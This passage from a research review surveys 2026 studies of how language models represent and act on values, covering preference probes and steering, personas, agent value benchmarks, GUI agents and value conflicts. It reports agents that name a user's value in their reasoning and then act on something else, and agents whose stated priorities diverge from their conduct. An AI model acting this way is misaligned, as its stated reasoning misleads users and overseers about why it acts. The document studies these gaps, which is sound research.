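They also paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions and added a response that carried out each task. Under Gemma's default persona, the probe scored the harmful version 4.52 lower on average. When a prompt told the model to play an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty, the probe scored the harmful version 1.15 higher. The text encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't change sign. This is good evidence that the vector encodes more than a description of the task, though the gap reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only after the response. In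 Qwen the gap narrowed without reversing.

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 23 by adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other, at a strength of at most 6% of the typical activation size. As they moved from steering against a task to steering toward it, the model's chance of choosing that task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect, and steering on only one task's tokens produced about half the change.

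Yet the model can choose without this vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, compared with only 75–96% when they removed a random direction. They suggest that many other directions contribute to the choice. They also say that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but that is hard to reconcile with the larger effect of removing a random one.

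The layers where preferences are readable also differ from the layers where steering works. A probe at layer 2 reached a correlation of about 0.6, and accuracy was highest between layers 26 and 35. Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. In another test, Gilg and colleagues copied activations from the end of a prompt into the same prompt with the two tasks in the opposite order. At layers 28 to 34 this reversed more than half of the choices, but from layer 35 it reversed almost none. A probe in those later layers can still read preferences accurately, even though the activations no longer influence the choice.

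### One value system or several

A prompt can give a language model a persona, or character to play. Gilg and colleagues compared the utilities of the default assistant with those of six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. No two personas' utilities had a correlation above 0.51, and the correlation between the evil persona's utilities and the assistant's was −0.15.

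The assistant's probe made predictions for the evil persona that correlated with that persona's utilities at 0.24. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, this correlation should have been about −0.15, like the one between the two personas' utilities. In all 42 combinations, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. Steering with the assistant's vector also worked for every other persona, moving choices from about 5% to 95% on average.

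These personas have different value systems, since they rank the same tasks differently, but they seem to share some of the machinery that marks an option as good. The sharing is only partial. When a probe trained on one non-assistant persona was used to predict the utilities of another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with those utilities and at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on.

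Gilg and colleagues found no sign that the assistant's preferences lie beneath those of other personas. After they accounted for both personas in a pair, the remaining part of the predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the assistant's. Some people think a single agent underlies every persona. This result is evidence against that agent being the assistant, but it can't rule out an agent whose preferences nobody has measured.

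Personas that come from further training may share less with the original model. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the original model's probe scored −0.10 when predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 when predicting the original's. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model's probe worked to some extent on all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the model. Model size, design or training method could each explain the difference.

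### Agents that choose the worse action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied action values, the future reward to expect from each available action. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B as agents in two tasks. In one, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid with obstacles. It sees only the neighbouring cells, but its prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In the other, WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits the instructions. The agents often repeated the same actions in loops, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated a pair of moves in 81% of its grid runs.

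In the grid, Luo and colleagues defined a move's value as minus the number of steps in the shortest remaining route on the known map, treating unseen cells as free. A move that leaves three steps is worth −3. In the shop, they had the model continue 40 times after clicking each product and used the average final reward as that product's value. They then trained probes on activations from before the model began its answer. The grid probe estimates the values of all four moves, and the shop probe predicts which of two products is worth more.

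In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34–58% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40–44% of states, and the reverse happened in 8–13%. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

An average of 40 runs is noisy, so some of the shop's labels must be wrong. But when the probe and the model disagree, a random label is equally likely to match either one, so noise can't explain why the probe was right so much more often than the model.

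It is less clear that the models had evaluated the actions and then failed to use the result. Another probe could read the known map from the same activations, and the network might represent distances to the goal as part of that map. A linear probe could hardly work out routes around obstacles from a plain list of blocked cells, so the network must do much of that computation itself. But it may compute the distances without ever using them to evaluate moves.

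### Natural Value Transport

Luo and colleagues first tried steering along the probe in the grid, making the smallest change in activations that would shift the probe's estimates by the desired amount. In the example of the van with two activations, raising the estimate by 1 this way adds 1 to the first activation and nothing to the second, the one later layers use. When a route really becomes safer by 1, the first activation changes by 1 and the second by 3.

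Natural Value Transport, or NVT, learns this second kind of change. It starts from pairs of situations. For each pair i, Δvᵢ is the difference in value and Δhᵢ is the difference in activations. The method then finds the matrix B that minimises

Σ cᵢ |Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ|² + λ|B|²

where cᵢ is the weight of the pair and λ penalises large entries in B. A probe predicts values from activations, while B predicts activations from values. To steer, engineers multiply B by the change in value they want and add the result to the activations.

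In the grid, each pair is two copies of a prompt that differ only in whether one cell is free or blocked, and Δv is the change in the probe's four estimates. In the shop, each pair is two products on the same page, and Δv is the difference in their average rewards. When Δv is a single number, as in the shop, B is essentially an average of activation differences weighted by the difference in value. This makes it similar to the difference in means, which also beat the probe in Llama-3.1-70B.

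Steering along the probe hardly changed the models' preferences at any layer, partly because it changed the activations only slightly. When Luo and colleagues made these changes as large as NVT's, steering worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks. NVT worked more consistently, especially in later layers. Random changes of the same size did not, and neither did a version of NVT with shuffled data.

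Luo and colleagues then combined the two methods while the agents were acting. The probe picked the better action, and NVT pushed the model towards it. The results are success rates for the grid and average rewards for the shop.

| Task and model | Probe right, model wrong | Result without steering | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 0.140 | 0.300 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.580 | 0.640 |
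| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.590 | 0.680 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The largest gain in the shop, from 0.358 to 0.452, came when steering changed 55% of the decisions it was applied to. The grid test used only 100 maps, so the rise from 0.58 to 0.64 is six extra successes and could be chance. The grid controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move, which may account for some of the improvement. Luo and colleagues chose not to let the probe select every action because they wanted to change the model's own choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering is better than following the probe's choices.

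### Why the same method works in one study and hardly in the other

The results most likely differ because of what each probe learned to predict. Gilg and colleagues' utilities come from the model's own choices, so activations that help produce a choice also help predict it. Luo and colleagues' values come from a map or from later rewards and often don't match the model's choice, so training a probe on them does not particularly favor the activations that drive that choice.

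*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model expects its current approach to succeed. Steering towards low values made the model reconsider its work on mathematics problems more often, but raising the value of an option in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often. A model's expectation of success can therefore affect how it works without affecting which option it picks.

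The target can't be the whole explanation, because the preference vector hardly steered Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe was more accurate there than in Gemma. At the layer used for steering, the probe's correlation was 0.946, compared with 0.874 in Gemma, but steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering moved them by at most 17 points. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen-3.5-122B sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering along one direction tends to be weaker in such models. That wouldn't explain the results for the two Qwen2.5 models, which don't route tokens this way.

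The layer probably matters less. Steering worked best at layer 23 of 62 in Gemma, and NVT used layer 51 of 64 for Qwen2.5-32B in the shop. But Luo and colleagues tested the probe's direction across the layers, so they didn't just miss the right one. The position in the text may matter more. Gilg and colleagues changed the activations at every token of both tasks, before the model had finished comparing them. In the grid, Luo and colleagues changed only those at the last token of the prompt, so later layers could still use the unaltered map from the earlier tokens.

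A model that responds to one kind of steering may not respond to another. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) added a vector for positive or negative feeling while models processed text about one of two meaningless "zones". They removed the vector before asking the models to choose a zone, and kept the text the same in every condition. The vector still shifted the choice in five of seven models. One of the two exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, the model in which the preference vector had worked almost perfectly.

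A direct test would train both kinds of probe on the same model and decisions, then steer along each probe's direction at the same tokens and layers. It should also include NVT, since a better way of finding the direction might work in Qwen-3.5-122B too.

### What linear methods can miss

Training can change how easily preferences can be read from a network and how much they affect choice. Berg and Kaiser found that the effect of hidden feeling on choice was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones in three smaller models. Direct preference optimisation made this information harder to read in two of them. The two studies used different models and measures, but together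 they suggest that a drop in a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that preferences affect the model's choices less.

The studies by Gilg and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues covered six open models in total, and both relied on linear methods. A network could use a value in a way that no single fixed direction captures. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for promoting a concept in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment when they moved it to another. So if one vector fails to steer a model, the model may still use the value.

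The experimenters also chose what counted as value. An agent that explores unseen cells in the grid may look wrong if the target treats all those cells as free, even if exploring is sensible. An engineer who wants to monitor how much weight a van gives to safety must also choose a target, and would have to test the probe on trips where the van drove dangerously, because a probe can detect danger correctly while the van keeps driving.

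## How agents act when a task sets values against each other

If a company asked its delivery agent whether safety matters more than speed, the agent would probably choose safety. That question names both values and offers a clear choice. At work, the same agent might have to fit a late parcel into a driver's schedule, with instructions that don't mention safety. It would have to open the driver's log to find out that the driver has already been on the road for nine hours. It might never open the log, or it might read it and still accept the route that the dispatch software suggests. Each step also changes what the agent sees next, so an early choice can settle the outcome before the agent has compared the two values.

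### Scoring what an agent does

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as agents on 4,335 tasks that each set two values against each other. The tasks take place in 394 simulated environments, which are small programs with records to read and tools for changing them. The 332 values come from psychological inventories, and some, such as closed-mindedness, are closer to personality traits than to things people care about.

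A language model wrote each task for a given environment and pair of values. Its instructions banned the names of the values, synonyms for them and words such as "dilemma", so the conflict had to come from deadlines, scarce resources or risks. The model also wrote a list of checkpoints for each value, describing what an agent that favoured it would do. Psychologists reviewed 5,120 candidate tasks, repaired or rewrote 693 and removed 785.

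Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, turned the checkpoints into a rubric, which is a list of scoring questions. It later acted as the judge, giving each agent 0, 1 or 2 on every question. Each question has a weight from 1 to 5, and an agent's adherence to a value in one task is

adherence = 10 × Σ(weight × score) / (2 × Σ weight)

Dong and colleagues describe one kind of conflict, between care and authority, in which a documented policy points towards rejecting a request but the records show that this would cause someone serious hardship. Suppose an agent has to clear a queue of applications for emergency housing by five o'clock, and the policy is to reject any application with a missing form. One applicant hasn't sent proof of income and, according to a note in another file, will lose her room tonight. The agent reads the policy and the note, rejects the application, and sends her a message saying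 which form is missing.

| Value | Scoring question | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Does the agent check the policy before deciding? | 2 | 2 |
| Authority | Does it apply the policy to the incomplete application? | 3 | 2 |
| Care | Does it look for signs of hardship? | 2 | 2 |
| Care | Does it act to prevent the hardship? | 3 | 1 |

Adherence is 10 for authority and 7 for care, so authority wins this task. Dong and colleagues count each value's wins across tasks, with a tie counting as half a win for each value, and fit Bradley-Terry scores to these counts to rank the values. The size of a win doesn't matter, so 10 against 7 counts the same as 7.1 against 7.

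The ranking also depends on how easy each value's questions are to satisfy. Checking a policy is a routine step, while preventing hardship takes initiative, so authority could often rank higher even if an agent gave both values equal weight. This makes comparisons between values less reliable than comparisons between two agents on the same tasks.

### Answers compared with conduct

Dong and colleagues also gave four of the models the tasks as multiple-choice questions. The table shows how each model ranked five moral values, first in its answers and then in its actions.

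| Model | Care | Loyalty | Fairness | Purity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 5 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 1 → 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 3 | 2 → 4 |

The rank correlation between answers and conduct is 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.1 for the other two models. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked authority first in its answers and last in its actions. These correlations are rough because they cover only five values, and the scoring method may explain some of the difference. A multiple-choice question makes the model pick one behaviour, while a single run can earn credit for both values under the rubric. Dong and colleagues also prove that the two profiles match when both methods produce the same distribution of evidence,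 but how often that happens has to be tested empirically.

The models behaved fairly similarly. Care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14 models, and authority or purity came last for 10. On a separate list of 14 everyday values, privacy was in the bottom three for every model. The shared tasks and rubrics may partly explain this similarity. If a task can't be finished without opening people's records, for example, any competent agent will score low on privacy. But the tasks allow other priorities, since GPT-5.4 Mini ranked care last and Grok 4.20 ranked authority first.

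### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, supplies its standing instructions and controls what information it receives at each step. The results so far come from ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Dong and colleagues also ran three of the models in Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, which are more elaborate harnesses.

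When the same model ran in different harnesses, its adherence to a value varied by more than 1 point out of 10 in 74% of cases, and by more than 2 points in 26%. Repeated runs of the same set-up had an average standard deviation of 0.31, so four repeats would typically span only about 0.6 points. Authority ranked last among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values in ReAct and second in Claude Code.

The same harness could also have opposite effects on two models. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's closed-mindedness score from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. Engineers therefore can't assume that a harness will affect every model the same way, and they have to test the combination of model and harness they plan to use.

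Dong and colleagues then tried to impose a new order on the five moral values, as far as possible from each model's usual one. They wrote the order, definitions and rules for resolving conflicts into a skill, which is a file of instructions that a harness makes available to the agent. They also tested the same material in an ordinary prompt. They report that agents given the skill put an average of 3.7 of the five values in exactly the right position, compared with 1.3 for agents given the prompt. However, the skill figure comes from the best harness for each model, while the prompt figure comes from ReAct.

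It is fairer to compare skills and prompts in the same harness. Across seven pairings of model and harness, agents given skills placed 2.7 values correctly on average, while agents given prompts placed 1.0, the same as a random order would. The advantage of skills was uneven. With them, GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole target order in Codex but got only one position right in OpenClaw.

### Can a model judge the agents?

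All of these scores depend on DeepSeek V3.2, which wrote the rubrics, applied them and was one of the models tested. To check its scoring, three psychologists scored 100 runs with the same rubrics, without seeing DeepSeek's scores. They agreed with DeepSeek in 92 runs on which value the agent had favoured, or that it had favoured neither. They also agreed with it on individual questions 91.8% of the time. In the most common disagreement, DeepSeek gave full credit where they gave half.

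That test shows that the judge applies a rubric much as people do, but both would go wrong if the rubric were bad. Another check is more reassuring about the rubrics: people assessed 300 runs as a whole, and their verdicts matched the rubric-based verdicts in 91.3% of cases. The judge is good enough for broad comparisons. Small differences between two values are less reliable, especially if one value more often receives partial credit, which the judge tends to inflate.

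### Naming a value and following a discount

A web page can also change what an agent does. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that click and type on graphical interfaces. They built copies of six kinds of website, including a shop and a restaurant guide, and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones. Some prompts described a user and a value she holds, such as tradition or frugality. Others gave a concrete preference, such as vegan food, or neither a value nor a preference.

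The prompts did change behaviour. For instance, an agent shopping for someone who cared about the welfare of people and nature tended to choose organic products. But agents also named a value in their reasoning and then acted on something else. One planned to find a family-owned or long-established café for Sarah, who values tradition, but then searched for coffee shops, filtered for ratings above four stars and picked the first result. Another reasoned about the environment but bought the item with the bigger discount.

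Agents made a similar error with frugality. When buying headphones, they chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. In runs with a stated value, GPT-4o averaged 5.86 steps without badges and 2.60 with them. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between tasks may explain some of that gap, although it remained after the researchers controlled for the type of task. Runs that served the stated value took an average of 1.77 more steps than runs that ignored it. Searching more may help, or some tasks may have both needed more steps and made the value easier to serve.

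When the prompt included no value or preference, the agents favoured cheap and highly rated products. The headphones they bought were priced at about the 9th percentile. A user who wanted good sound would have had an agent that strongly preferred saving money, though nobody had asked it to.

The gap between reasoning and action has at least two possible explanations. The page may not have shown which cafés were family-owned, so the agent used ratings instead. Or the written reasoning may have had little influence on the choice, much as the agents Luo and colleagues studied could represent a better action internally and still take a worse one. Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't tell from the logs which explanation is right. They also tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current agents. Their result is still a good reason not to accept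 a sentence such as "Sarah values tradition" as evidence that the agent acted on that value.

### Pressure and criticism

The situation affects which value a model favours, even without tools or web pages. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on conflicts between basic human values. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse and would lose the record by stopping to help. GPT-4o wrote 1,440 questions from such scenarios and scored the models' answers. Its scores correlated with people's scores about as well as people's scores correlated with one another (0.748 and 0.760).

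The models first rated how closely 40 short descriptions of people matched their own principles. In the concrete conflicts, all ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority than their ratings had suggested, while nine gave conformity and power lower priority. A model's ratings were therefore an imperfect guide even to its other written answers.

To add pressure, Zhang and colleagues told the models that any delay would cause total systemic failure. The models had to choose one value over the other, without proposing a compromise. Security scores were higher than in the ordinary conflicts for all ten models, by an average of 0.58 on a six-point scale, and hedonism scores were lower for all ten, by an average of 0.47. Achievement scores rose in nine models, and tradition scores fell in nine.

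This change may be reasonable, because someone who hears that a system is about to fail should think more about security. The result therefore doesn't show that pressure distorts a model's values. The prompt also banned compromise, which could change the choices by itself. Three versions of the prompt with different levels of urgency produced similar changes in one model, but those results don't distinguish between these explanations.

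In another test, the models had to assess critics' claim that prioritising a value can cause harm, and discuss the value's downsides. GPT-4o rated each answer from −2 (strong rejection of the value) to +2 (strong defence of it).

| Value | Average rating when asked for criticism | Models with a rating of 0 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.79 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.57 | 10 of 10 |
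| Benevolence | +0.24 | 5 of 10 |
| Security | +0.03 | 5 of 10 |
| Stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity, tradition | Below 0 | 0 of 10 |

A negative rating may only mean that the model followed the prompt, which asked for downsides. The positive ratings are more informative, because the models kept defending universalism (concern for all people and nature) and self-direction when asked to criticise them. But the models didn't always prioritise the values they had defended in essays when they had to choose between values. Under pressure, self-direction became a lower priority in most models, while achievement became a higher one even though every model was willing to criticise it.

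Direct instructions had a larger effect than either test. When a prompt made one value the supreme principle, that value rose to first place in all 20 trials across two models, even when the value was power. A model's resistance to a critical question is therefore weak protection against an operator who orders different priorities.

### An agent with explicit weights

The agents described so far have no written weights, so their priorities have to be inferred from what they do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent that starts from a list of weights instead. Their system, ValuePlanner, controls a character in a simulated home who has no assigned task and must decide what to do. It has seven values: physical security, security of the surroundings, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (caring for the home) and enrichment. It aims to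 maximise

total value gain = Σ w · ΔV

where w is the list of seven weights, ΔV is the list of gains from one step, and the sum covers the whole run. This is a weighted sum, so it can't guarantee a minimum for any value.

The planning loop works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a list of goals, each a lasting state of the home, such as a filled cup.
2. The model then criticises the list, asking whether other goals would gain more under the weights, and revises it. The main experiments used four rounds of this.
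3. A conventional planning program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the next goal. If none exists under the rules of the simulated home, the program reports this.
4. After each success or failure, the language model reconsiders the remaining goals. If the character is already at the fridge, for example, it might fetch the milk for a later goal.

ValuePlanner averaged a total value gain of 17.08 across ten scenarios, compared with 11.91 for the best of four other agents. More rounds of criticism raised the gain, which was 12.42 without any. The gain was higher, at 18.30, when the agent did not reconsider its plan after each goal. Another language model estimated all these gains, so Zhang and colleagues checked its estimates by asking 13 people to compare pairs of runs and choose which served each value better. Their choices correlated strongly with the model's estimates.

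In a second study, people watched 16 runs without seeing the weights and tried to rank the character's seven values. Their rankings were clearly closer to the true order than random ones. When a language model inferred the priorities from behaviour, agreement with the assigned weights was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.81 for a simple ReAct agent, so a high value gain doesn't necessarily make an agent's priorities easier to recognise.

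The main advantage of explicit weights is that engineers can predict how the agent will act. When the researchers moved weight from hedonism to stewardship in steps of 0.1, the character's gains shifted from leisure to housework, as expected. They also kept the weights fixed and changed the starting state. An exhausted character who valued achievement slept first, then pursued achievement. Its priorities hadn't changed, as the written weights show, but someone who saw only the nap might conclude that it cared most about physical security.

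Explicit weights also help engineers locate errors. Suppose a character gives stewardship a weight of 0.7 and hedonism 0.3. Cleaning the kitchen would gain 4 for stewardship, worth 2.8 after weighting, and playing a game would gain 5 for hedonism, worth 1.5. If the character plays the game, engineers can check whether the language model failed to apply the weights or overestimated the gain in hedonism, which would have to be above 9.3 to justify the choice. When the same agent ranks values differently in Codex and in OpenClaw, engineers have no such calculation to check.

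However, the researchers set these weights rather than having the agent learn them, and the planning program checks only whether a plan is possible, not whether it is the best one. The language model still has to estimate how much each action serves each value. If it overestimates how much tidying serves a value, the character will tidy too much even with the weights its designers intended.
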